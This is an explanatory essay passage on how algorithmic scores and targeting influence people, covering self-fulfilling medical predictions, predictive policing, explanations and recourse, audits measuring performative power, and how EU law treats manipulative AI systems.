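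In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) studied this kind of influence using a fictitious algorithm. Participants took a personality test and got what they thought was a computer's analysis of it. In some experiments, the supposed algorithm openly recommended certain political candidates or dating partners. In others, it promoted them covertly by showing their photographs more often to make them familiar. Open recommendations influenced participants' choices of political candidates, while covert promotion influenced their choices of dating partners.

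Perhaps people accept advice about political candidates but want to feel that attraction is their own. That explanation came after the results, and the contrast between politics and dating rests on only four experiments and needs independent replication. The candidates were also strangers to the participants, and a voter who already knows the parties has much more to weigh against a recommendation.

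In a later study, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Matute and two colleagues had people judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging for themselves. An organisation can easily apply this finding by hiding the score until the person has written down her own judgement.

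People can also infer a score that nobody shows them. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue that a targeted advertisement acts as an implied label. When people thought they had been shown an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product because of their online behaviour, they saw themselves as greener. They were then more interested in the product and more willing to give to an environmental charity. The effect appeared only if the label roughly fitted their past behaviour.

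Here the advertisement changes people's view of themselves because they know that it targets them, even though disclosure usually looks like a protection. A gym member who gets "back on track" offers every week may decide that she is someone who gives up. A betting firm that calls a heavy gambler a VIP could do more harm. No experiment supports either example, and labels can also encourage good habits. Wang and colleagues describe a similar effect in an imaginary driving-licence test, where teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

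### When accurate predictions harm patients

The person who sees a score is often a doctor, teacher or police officer, and the person scored experiences only what that professional does with it. The review by Fybish and Susnjak already described the case of a patient who dies after a gloomy prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why a hospital could miss such harm. The paper calls a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if using it makes a group of patients worse off while it still separates high-risk from low-risk patients well.

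For example, suppose a hospital treats 200 cancer patients with radiotherapy, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 40% of the fast-growing group and 70% of the slow-growing group survive for a year. A model trained on their records predicts exactly these survival rates. The hospital decides that radiotherapy is too hard on people who will probably die anyway, and stops giving it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Without radiotherapy, one-year survival in the fast-growing group falls from 40% to 10%.

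| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Share of patients for whom the likelier outcome was wrong | 35% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Hospitals commonly use it to judge such models. Here the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.81 because the model has caused 30 more deaths, all in the group it had marked as likely to die.

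A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would detect a problem in this case because the model predicted 40% survival and only 10% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model will predict 10% for the fast group. It will then be accurate on every measure, but nobody in that group will get radiotherapy, and patients will die as a result. This is one of the stable points described earlier.

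Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts, and so has not improved them. A hospital needs to know whether patients do better with the model than without it, which usually takes a randomised trial. It can also ask for a prediction under each treatment instead of a single survival figure, as Boeken and colleagues recommend.

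Withholding radiotherapy is a constraint, like refusing the loan in the earlier example. The case would be different if a doctor told a patient that she had a 10% chance and she turned radiotherapy down because she took this to be her chance with treatment. She would be acting on a false belief she got from someone she has good reason to trust. If the doctor believed it too, no one would be manipulating her in the ordinary sense, but her choice would still be no freer.

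### A school warning system and a police list

People may hardly respond to a score at all, rather than respond harmfully. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a risk score for each pupil, in the hope that they will help those who might not graduate. Juan Perdomo and his colleagues studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The scores may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data couldn't rule out no benefit at all. Liu and colleagues summarise the effect as weak or null.

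A teacher who already knows that a pupil skips lessons learns little from a score that reflects the same thing, and the score does not itself provide tutoring. Perdomo and colleagues also found that much of the risk depends on the pupil's surroundings. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils. The advising programme at Georgia State, which did raise graduation rates, combined data with advice.

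On this evidence, the Wisconsin scores were not a form of manipulation, pressure or constraint. They would become a constraint if a school used them to keep pupils out of harder courses. A teacher who told a fourteen-year-old that the computer predicted he would drop out could be using a position of trust to pressure him, whatever she hoped to achieve.

The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it thought likely to break the law, based partly on a score that gave points for past arrests, including arrests that led to no conviction. Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on the list, often without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime, where they questioned relatives and wrote fines for things like overgrown grass. The newspaper counted nearly 1,000 targets over five years. Deputies visited one fifteen-year-old's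 home at least 21 times in about five months.

These visits were wrong even though nobody hid them, because deputies pressured families with fines and the threat of arrest, and families couldn't decline to take part. The visits could also confirm the score, because deputies are more likely to find an offence at a house they visit 21 times than at one they never visit. The sheriff's office credited the programme with reducing burglaries and thefts, but the newspaper found similar falls in neighbouring areas. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit by four residents and admitted violating their constitutional rights.

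Professionals don't always do what a score suggests. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but mostly ignored it. Scores can also widen people's options. New Jersey replaced judges' discretion over pretrial detention with an algorithmic assessment in 2017, and detention fell by 67%, although Liu and colleagues warn that such changes often coincide with other reforms.

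A score can still be hard to dispute once a judge has seen it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, blames the opacity of the models and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. She also objects to the kind of evidence a score provides. In her example, 99% of the people at a concert didn't buy a ticket. If a court convicted you on that figure, your decision to buy one would be meaningless. Similarly, a defendant can give a judge her reasons for staying out of trouble, but those reasons don't affect a score built from other people's records.

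### Explanations that help and explanations that steer

An explanation helps people contest their scores. In Wang and colleagues' imaginary state, teenagers who fail the risk test have a right to appeal but can't use it effectively, because they don't know why they failed. European law gives some people a right to an explanation. Even where the law doesn't require one, a useful explanation should include the data that went into the score, since many mistakes are simple errors, such as counting somebody else's unpaid bill.

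Suppose a lender approves anyone with 60 points, and an applicant has 52. Each of the following would have been enough on its own:

- She clears £1,500 of card debt, for 8 more points.
- She pays her salary into an account with this lender, for another 8.
- The lender deletes a missed payment that she never missed, for 10.

The refusal letter has room for only one of three reasons. "You would have been approved if you had banked with us" is true, but it encourages the applicant to open an account with the lender. The reason about card debt is also true, and acting on it may be good for her, but it could take her a year of saving. Only the third reason would lead her to the error. By choosing which reason to give, the lender decides what she does next without telling a lie.

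Researchers call advice like this recourse, meaning steps that would get a person a different result. It is designed to influence what people do, and they ask for it because they want help getting a loan. On Klenk's account, it would be manipulation if the lender picked the step for its own benefit and let the applicant think it was the only one. An auditor could look for this by computing every easy route to approval for a sample of refused applicants, then checking whether the lender favours the routes that make it money in its letters.

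Recourse can also mislead in more ordinary ways. A step that raises her score may not improve her ability to repay, as with the store cards earlier. The lender may also retrain the model while she is saving, so she comes back with 60 points and finds she now needs 65. Lenders that give advice should say how long they will honour it.

Explanations can mislead experts too. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They wrote explanations that matched its decisions closely but mentioned other, related features instead. Law students who knew some machine learning were far more willing to trust the model after reading these than after reading an explanation that named race and gender. Because an explanation can closely match a model's outputs without naming the features the model uses, the auditor has to test the model itself,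 for example by changing one feature and checking whether the score changes.

### Are simple models better?

Pfau and Jung advise developers to prefer simple models, and there is a better argument for this in the example of the lender's letter than the one they give. If the score is a sum of five items, the lender can print the whole table of points on the back of the letter instead of selecting which reasons to mention, as somebody always has to when there are 500 features.

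Simple models needn't be much less accurate, either. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas that a person could work out by hand did essentially as well as machine learning on a range of tasks. This won't hold for every task (reading X-rays, for example, takes a more complex model), but a developer should at least try a simple model before claiming that a complicated one is necessary.

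It is less clear whether simplicity helps people use a model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate prices with the help of a model. Its predictions were the same for everyone, but participants differed in how many features they saw and whether they saw the formula. People who saw the formula and few features were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

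The volunteers in that experiment used predictions to guess prices and were not being scored themselves. A refused applicant has a stronger motive to check the arithmetic. Still, an organisation shouldn't count a visible formula as human oversight until it has planted some errors and checked whether its staff catch them.

Pfau and Jung apply the same thinking to the loss function, suggesting that a count of wrong predictions may help untrained people oversee a model more than logistic loss, a technical measure. The count is easier to understand, but in the cancer example the share of wrong predictions fell from 35% to 20% while more patients died, so an easy measure can falsely reassure people. A simple score can also be used to pressure people, as in Pasco County, where the point system was simple enough for a deputy to explain on the doorstep.

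### Showing the score, the format and the uncertainty

Withholding a score from the scored person prevents anchoring, but it also prevents her from finding mistakes. It makes sense when the organisation wants to learn her opinion and the score would influence it, as with film ratings, but only until she has given that opinion. If the score decides whether she gets a loan or a visit from the police, hiding it protects the organisation more than it protects her. For professionals who use scores, when they see the score matters more than whether they see it. A nurse can record her own view before seeing the score and revise it afterwards, which also shows the hospital how often the score changed her mind.

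The gym has less reason to show its forecast at all. A member can't correct a prediction that she will quit, and it may discourage her. Telling her that she came six times last month gives her a fact she can use without predicting anything about her character. Her trainer might need to know that she is at risk of leaving, but the gym should also tell him what it expects him to do about it. Otherwise he may do nothing, as many people seem to when they are given a new score.

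Showing a vague number instead of a precise one made no detectable difference in the joke experiment, where the gaps were 0.77 and 0.80 stars respectively. Bars influenced people less than numbers did in that experiment, but a second experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues didn't confirm this for the distorted predictions. In the second experiment, the gap depended on whether people answered in the format they had just seen. It was about 0.75 stars if they did and 0.52 if they didn't, for example if they saw a bar and then typed a number. Asking for answers in a different format from the prediction is an easy way to weaken an anchor, though it doesn't remove it.

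The argument for showing a range is that it is more honest. Someone who sees a 20% risk knows that the outcome is uncertain, but not how far off the 20% itself might be, and the error can be large for a patient unlike those in the training data. How much a rating sways people depends on how reliable they think the system is, so accurately stating its usual error might also reduce its influence. On the jokes, the system was typically wrong by about 0.7 stars, which none of the displays in the table would have shown.

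People may not notice a statement of how uncertain a score is. McNee, Lam and colleagues (2003) added a display of prediction confidence to a recommender system and found that new users were less likely than experienced ones to notice, understand or use it. A little training improved its use, but it made experienced users much less satisfied with the system. A film site might drop the feature for that reason, but a hospital should be slower to do so, because users who learn how uncertain the predictions are may be right to like them less.

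Uncertainty in a score matters most near a threshold. If a hospital phones every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, and one patient's estimate is 47% with a plausible range of 35% to 60%, the nurse should see the range, because the 47% alone gives her no reason to call.

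## Measuring how much a model changes behaviour

Showing a nurse the range around a patient's risk might change whom she phones, or it might change very little, as the dropout scores in Wisconsin seem to have done. To find out, an auditor has to compare what people do with what they would have done under a different system. The auditor can't observe the same people under both systems at once, so she needs a comparison group.

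### Setting up an audit

Suppose the auditor wants to test the gym app that times its contract offers to members' low moods. She first chooses which members to study. If she includes only those who received an offer, she will miss anyone the model did not select, including those the gym chose not to remind about their renewal.

Next she chooses the outcome, such as contracts signed within a week or money spent over a year. The measured effect can depend on this choice, because an offer may only bring forward a contract that a member would have signed next month anyway.

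She should choose the comparison algorithm just as carefully. If she compares the timed offers with no offers, she measures the combined effect of the discount and the timing. To isolate the effect of the timing, she should compare them with the same offers sent on a fixed day each month.

She also needs a distance measure, which turns a difference in outcomes into a number. For spending, this can be the difference in pounds. Choosing one for a video app is harder. If she counts only total minutes watched, the distance is zero when someone replaces an hour of gardening videos with an hour of poker videos.

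Finally, she randomises, either by assigning each person to one algorithm for the whole trial or by randomly picking one each time someone opens the app. The second method gets more data from each person, but it assumes that what people see on one visit doesn't affect what they do on the next. Contract offers break this assumption, because a member who signs on Monday doesn't need an offer on Tuesday. The gym should therefore randomise by member, or by branch if members share discount codes.

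### The formula for performative power

Hardt and colleagues combine these choices in their definition of performative power. Number the people from 1 to $n$. Let $z_i$ be the data of person $i$ under the current algorithm, $z_i^f$ the data she would produce if the firm switched to algorithm $f$, and $d$ the distance measure. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of algorithms the firm could use, its performative power is

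$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d(z_1, z_1^f) + \dots + d(z_n, z_n^f)}{n}\right]$$

The fraction is the average distance between what people do now and what they would do under $f$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance variation. The "sup" is the largest value this average can reach or approach as $f$ varies.

An auditor can't try every algorithm in $\mathcal{F}$, but the largest effect is at least as big as the effect of any one of them. If the timed offers raise the share of members who sign a contract by 5 percentage points, the gym's performative power over contracts is at least 0.05. An untested algorithm might raise the share by 20 percentage points, so a small measured effect is poor evidence that a firm has little power.

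A trial can also underestimate the effect of the algorithm it tests. The formula averages the size of each person's change, so increases and decreases both count. But each person in a trial is exposed to only one algorithm, so the auditor has to compare group averages, in which increases and decreases can cancel out. Suppose a 6 am reminder raises the chance of a visit by 0.10 for early risers and lowers it by 0.10 for night-shift workers, and the two groups are the same size. The trial will show no overall effect. If the auditor analyses the groups separately and averages the sizes of the two effects, she gets a lower bound of 0.10 on the average size of the change.

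All these bounds apply only to the people and algorithms in the audit. They are also estimates, and in a small sample, chance alone can produce an apparent effect.

### Why personalisation increases power and competition reduces it

Hardt and colleagues study what affects performative power in a model where people change their behaviour to get a good result from a classifier, but only if the result is worth the effort. Suppose a gym gives a free massage to members who visit often enough, and every member would make up to three extra visits to get one. Ann normally comes twice a month, Ben five times and Cara nine times.

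With a single target, the gym can influence only one of them. A target of five visits leads Ann to make three more, but Ben and Cara already meet it. A target of eight leads Ben to make three more, but Ann gives up on it and Cara carries on as before. The average change is at most one visit, whatever the target. If the gym sets personal targets of five, eight and twelve, all three make three extra visits, so the average change is three. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in their model, only people's willingness to make an effort limits the performative power of a firm that can fully personalise its rule.

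Alternatives reduce this power. If Ann could spend her time on something else she values as much as two visits, she would make only one extra visit for the massage. Hardt and colleagues show that when two firms offer identical services, each firm's performative power falls to zero in equilibrium, if we count only rules that don't lose the firm money. Anyone who faces a stricter demand at one firm goes to the other. Economists have a similar result for prices, in which two sellers of the same product undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

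The result about competition assumes that people can switch freely and always take the better offer. Someone whose friends all use one social network can't easily switch, and neither can a gym member with a twelve-month contract. A firm may therefore still have power even when it has a competitor.

### The Powermeter experiment

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. The question came from a competition case. Google had moved rival shopping-comparison services down its results and shown its own in prominent boxes. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for this in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

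The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. It left some pages unchanged. On others, it swapped two of the first three ordinary results, hid the shopping boxes, sometimes along with the advertisements, or combined hiding with a swap. On Bing, the only change was a swap of the first two results. The extension recorded the position of each click but not what people had searched for.

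Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension, which recorded 56,971 clicks from their everyday searches, nearly 99% of them on Google. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages that the extension couldn't reliably rearrange. That left 45,625 clicks.

| Change to the Google page | Clicks lost by the first result |
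|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | Over 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, and moved down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added, and moved down one place | 66% |

The 42% comes from the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, the first search result's click rate fell from 43% to 24%, a 44% drop. Powermeter never added anything to a page, so the "added" rows compare pages where it left the boxes or advertisements in place with pages where it hid them. These rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3.2% of the total. They account for fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among seven arrangements, so the 66% is much less certain than the 42%.

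To turn a percentage like this into performative power, an auditor needs the base click rate. Suppose the first result normally gets a click 40% of the time. A 42% cut then lowers the click rate by $0.40 \times 0.42 = 0.168$, so the search engine's performative power over clicks on that result is at least that much. If the base rate were 2%, the same cut would be a change of only 0.0084. The result also depends on the distance measure. If the auditor adds up the sizes of the changes for every result on the page, and all the lost clicks go to other results, the figure doubles to 0.336.

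Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that checked its ranking against its own click records would therefore find apparent support for any of the orders in the experiment. But position doesn't explain all the clicks, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. This suggests that Google had ranked it first for a good reason.

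The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they may not be typical, and the Bing results come from only about 600 searches. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the UK. They kept the changes small because the method assumes that one rearranged page doesn't affect how people use the next. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's case, had to end after a week because the changes made the search results worse for users.

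They also sketch how to use clicks to estimate the effect on a rival business. If 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results, then 56% of its visitors come through a top-two Google result. If the site loses an average of 53% of those clicks, a little below the 66% in the table, Google could redirect about 30% of its traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption and the 53% depends on the least certain row of the table.

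Other researchers have used the same method to study the AI-written summaries that Google puts above some search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

 

This difference doesn't prove that the summaries were the cause, because Google may show them mostly for simple questions, where people would have clicked on fewer results anyway. To avoid this problem, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had an extension hide the summaries for a random group of users. They report in ProMarket that summaries cut clicks to other sites by 39.8% when they appeared. Over 1,000 people took part for two weeks, and each stayed in the same group throughout, so this trial doesn't need Powermeter's assumption that searches are independent.

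### Swapping people's advertisements

Another team used a browser extension to test how much it matters whether people see their own advertisements or someone else's. They paired participants at random. For the first week, participants saw their usual advertisements. In the second week, the extension replaced each advertisement with one that websites had served to the participant's partner. There were only 123 clicks on more than 300,000 advertisements, too few to be useful, so the researchers asked the 244 people who finished the study to rate their interest in the advertisements from 1 to 7.

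People preferred the advertisements targeted at them to those targeted at their partner, giving them average scores of 3.89 and 2.74, though even the higher score was slightly below the neutral point of 4. But after a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, people were 16.9% more interested in them than before the swap and felt 17.7% better represented by them. Interest in their own advertisements fell by 1.6%.

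Familiarity may therefore explain part of targeting's apparent success. If a site keeps showing someone running shoes, she could become more interested in them, and the site's operators could then take her interest as proof that she already had it.

Every pair swapped in the same week, so no group kept its usual advertisements for comparison. The change might have had another cause, such as answering the survey a second time, but then interest in people's own advertisements should probably have risen too. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw their usual advertisements on their phones, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

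### Using display positions instead of an experiment

Existing records sometimes contain something close to an experiment. Many sites score items precisely but have to put them into separate slots. If one advertisement scores 7.01 and another 7.00, they are almost equally good, yet the first gets the top slot. Comparing clicks on advertisements just above and just below the boundary estimates how much the slot itself affects clicks.

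Hardt and colleagues show how to turn such an estimate into a lower bound on performative power. They use a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, in which the first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second. The second slot averaged about 0.023 clicks per view, so moving up increased clicks by 21%. An advertisement that dropped from first to second would lose about 17% of its clicks, much less than an ordinary result lost in the Powermeter experiment.

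The bound of 0.0048 describes what would happen if the firm swapped the two slots for everyone. It assumes that the near ties are typical and that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what anyone else clicks on.

That last assumption is doubtful on a social network, where people respond to each other. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that chooses whose behaviour its users can observe. In the model, revealing more about the users most inclined to act raises activity across the whole network. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few scattered users could miss most of this effect.

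### What an average leaves out

A large effect on behaviour is not by itself evidence of manipulation. People may click on the first search result because they trust the search engine to put the best one there, which is often sensible. Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a way to find situations worth investigating, and say that a claim of harm needs further arguments. To apply the tests for manipulation, an auditor must learn why people respond. One way is to send a third random group the same message along with the reason for sending it, as suggested earlier for the gym's low-mood offers.

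Averages can also hide a few people who are badly affected. Suppose the gym has 10,000 members and its offers raise average spending by £1 a month. Everyone could be spending £1 more, or 200 members could be spending £50 more and the rest the same. With pounds as the distance measure, performative power is the same in both cases. Adding a second outcome, such as whether a member has fallen behind on bills, would make the auditor much more likely to detect the second case.

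She should also estimate the effect separately for groups who might be vulnerable, such as members in debt, though this requires a large trial. If about 40% of members sign a contract and each arm of the trial has 2,000 members, the margin of error on the difference between the arms is about 3 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the membership, it is nearly 10 points. To reduce that to 3 points, she would need about 20,000 members in each arm.

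Looking at many groups, like looking at many outcomes, makes a chance result more likely. The auditor should choose a few groups before seeing the results and check any surprise in a new trial. In the advertising study, interest seemed to fall further among participants who were not white or not men. That would mean targeting had been worth more to them than it was on average. But the study had only 30 Black participants, for example, so the pattern needs checking in a larger sample.

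### Long-run holdout groups

Some changes take longer than a typical trial. In the earlier poker example, a system that shows only poker videos and one that shows only gardening videos would each average 3.5 clicks from the user in the first week. A one-week trial that counted clicks would show no difference between them, even though the poker system had raised her chance of clicking on a poker video from 0.2 to 0.8.

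A holdout group is a random share of users, perhaps 2%, whom the firm keeps on the comparison algorithm for months or years. If the holdout group sees gardening videos and everyone else sees poker videos, their clicks will clearly differ after a month. The auditor can then show both groups the same mixture of videos for a few days. If one group clicks on 80% of the poker videos and the other on 20%, the system has changed what people like as well as what they see.

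People who leave can distort the comparison. If a new algorithm drives away the members who hate it, the ones who remain will seem happy with it. The auditor should follow everyone she originally assigned, including people who deleted the app, at least through a survey or their payment records.

A holdout also can't measure changes that happened before it began, such as changes in which accounts people on X followed, so the auditor should include new users from the day they join.

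Keeping people on a comparison algorithm for a year may be unfair if the new one would clearly help them, as with the hospital's phone calls. With free bets, the people outside the holdout are at risk, so a betting firm should decide in advance how large a difference in losses would make it stop the trial and withdraw the offers.

### Asking about regret

Surveying people a few weeks later can help distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. The auditor should survey both groups, because some people regret purchases that no message prompted.

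Of the 1,000 persuadable customers in the section on labels, 100 buy without a message and 300 buy with one. Suppose that a month later, 10 of the 100 and 90 of the 300 regret buying. The message caused 200 extra purchases and 80 extra regrets, so if it didn't change how the original 100 felt, customers regretted 40% of the purchases it caused. The shop could report a lower figure, 30%, by counting regrets among all the buyers it messaged.

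People's memories are unreliable, so the survey should show them the message or purchase it asks about. In the advertising study, participants recognised only 41% of the advertisements they had seen, and thought they recognised 21% of those they hadn't. People who regret a purchase may be more or less willing to answer than others, so it is important to report how many in each group replied.

A person whose tastes have changed may have no regrets. The poker fan could sincerely say she is glad she found poker, and someone who never realises that a message misled her will not complain about it. An auditor can ask people at the start what they want from the app and compare this with their later answers. The registration for Agarwal and Sen's trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, includes a survey on how much people value the summaries. This is useful because a drop in clicks could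 mean either that people had found their answer or that they had missed something better.

### What outside auditors can get access to

A firm can run all these tests on its own users, but outsiders usually have less access. *Outer Limits* (2026) gives two examples from Facebook: the emotional contagion study, which altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people, and an experiment on voting messages with 61 million people.

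Researchers can create fake accounts, or sock puppets, and record what the algorithm shows them, or ask real users to share what they see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that the results of such audits can be hard to reproduce and may soon go out of date. Sock puppets also have no behaviour to change, so they can show how a system treats different users but not how much it influences them.

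Some auditors use the tools that platforms offer to advertisers. According to *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), these tools can make certain audits difficult. For example, LinkedIn's reports didn't break down an ad's viewers by gender or age. The work also takes a lot of money and time.

Browser extensions measure real behaviour, but they can only hide or rearrange what a site sends, unless the researchers supply other content. Browser makers can also change what extensions are allowed to do, and extensions don't work inside most phone apps. An outsider couldn't use one to test the gym's offers.

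*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers can also use social networks that let outsiders modify components of the service, changing what real users see and measuring their likes and reposts directly. The results might not carry over to the large closed networks, because people who choose an open network may differ from those who use closed ones.

Independent experiments also raise questions of consent. *Outer Limits* cites a case in which researchers posted comments in a Reddit discussion group without asking the community or disclosing that AI had written them. The paper's own tool avoids this by showing constructed posts only to participants, without publishing them to Reddit, but researchers still have to deal with participants' consent and any deception of them.

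The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. This data could help an auditor examine subgroups or past changes, but the rule doesn't give researchers the right to run new experiments, and it doesn't cover a company as small as a gym chain.

The auditor will need an agreement with the gym. The agreement should give her the random assignments, the messages, and the outcomes for every member in the trial, including those who left, and it should let her publish what she finds. If the gym gives her only the average change in sales, she can't tell whether 200 members account for the whole change.

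## Checking the system against the law

An experiment can show that a system changed what people bought, but that alone is not illegal. A regulator has to prove something more, which varies by statute.

Suppose an online retailer uses browsing hours, failed card payments and cancelled orders to predict when each customer is in distress. When a customer's distress score is high, the retailer emails them a discount that expires at midnight. It tested the timing by sending the discount to 1,000 customers on a fixed day and to another 1,000 on a night when their score was high. In the first group 60 customers bought something, compared with 110 in the second. The average purchase cost €120.

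The timing caused about 50 extra purchases, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody can tell which of the 110 buyers would not have bought otherwise. If the timing put nobody off, the chance that it caused any one buyer's purchase is about 50 in 110, or 45%. A customer who sued on these figures alone would lose in a court that requires her claim to be more likely true than not, but a regulator can rely on the effect across the whole group.

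### The AI Act's two bans

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act could apply. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Each ban applies only if the system also distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A large company that breaks them risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

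*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) is the fullest official interpretation of the bans. The Commission approved the draft in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that July. DLA Piper (2025) describes the draft as neither binding nor authoritative, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. No authority seems to have announced a fine under either ban by December 2026, so lawyers still rely on the Commission's examples.

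The Act covers only AI systems, which have to infer their outputs from data. A model trained on past purchases normally qualifies. If the retailer's staff had themselves decided to email everyone who visits after midnight, the Act probably wouldn't apply, but consumer law would.

Under Article 5(1)(a), the regulator first examines the technique. The Act uses "subliminal" for things people can't consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes past too quickly. The customer can read the discount email, so it isn't subliminal in this sense, although Greenstein describes nudges that way. If the email gives a deadline but the same discount is back the next morning, it is deceptive. If the deadline is real, the regulator has to argue that timing the email to her distress is manipulative. The guidelines support this argument because they count messages tailored to a person's weaknesses as a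 possible manipulative technique.

The ban applies even when no one intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The guidelines include systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training. The Act's recitals also cover people who are aware of a technique and still can't resist it, so the same commentary is too narrow when it describes the ban as aimed at influence people don't notice.

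Article 5(1)(b) does not require a special technique, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It covers a customer of the retailer who is deep in debt, or one whose depression amounts to a disability. According to the guidelines, loneliness is not such a situation, because anyone can experience it. The regulator would therefore have to use Article 5(1)(a) for a lonely customer, even if the retailer treated her exactly like the one in debt.

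The next element is material distortion of behaviour, which must be the system's aim or effect. Under Article 5(1)(a), the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The retailer's trial shows that people bought more, but not that they decided badly. They may have bought more because high scores come in the evening, when people have time to shop. The regulator would want a third group that got the discount at the same hour on nights when their scores were low. If this group bought as little as the fixed-day group, the hour wouldn't explain the difference. A survey about regret would also help.

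Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Each email adds an average of €6 to a customer's spending (5% of €120). A customer who gets two a month therefore spends an extra €144 a year, which adds up to €28.8 million across 200,000 customers. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a group of persons, which helps a regulator who wants to add up small losses. Article 5(1)(b) mentions only harm to a person, though under the recitals harm can build up over time.

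As with the gym's offers, most of the loss may fall on a few people. If 2,000 customers account for half the extra spending, they each lose €7,200 a year. A regulator could then make a strong case from their records alone, but it would first have to get them from the retailer.

The last element is causation. The technique has to distort the decision, and the distorted decision has to lead to the harm. A customer who has lost her job may fall behind on rent whether or not she buys a €120 coat, so the regulator can't just count how many high-scoring customers are in arrears. It has to compare arrears in the two arms of the trial, and the retailer may never have collected that information. Causation is easier to show because the Act requires only that harm be reasonably likely.

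In an example from the Commission's guidelines that is close to this case, a firm uses a predictive algorithm to aim advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. The Commission considers this prohibited. Personalised recommendations based on customers' preferences fall outside the bans if the system is transparent and respects their choices, and the recitals protect common and legitimate advertising that complies with other law. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that compliance with data protection and platform rules can help a firm defend itself.

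A retailer that offers expensive credit to people it predicts are in debt runs a real risk of breaching the AI Act. A retailer that occasionally sells a lonely customer a discounted coat probably doesn't, even if the timing of the offer persuades them to buy.

### Undue influence in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Such a practice is "aggressive", and therefore unlawful, if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to make her take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The directive doesn't require significant harm or, unlike the equitable doctrine described earlier, a relationship of trust.

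Undue influence requires pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a phone company whose couriers brought contracts to customers' doors and waited while they signed. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for instance, the courier warned that any delay would mean worse terms. A discount that expires at midnight is a similar warning. But closing an email is easier than sending away a courier, so the retailer would argue that it applied no real pressure.

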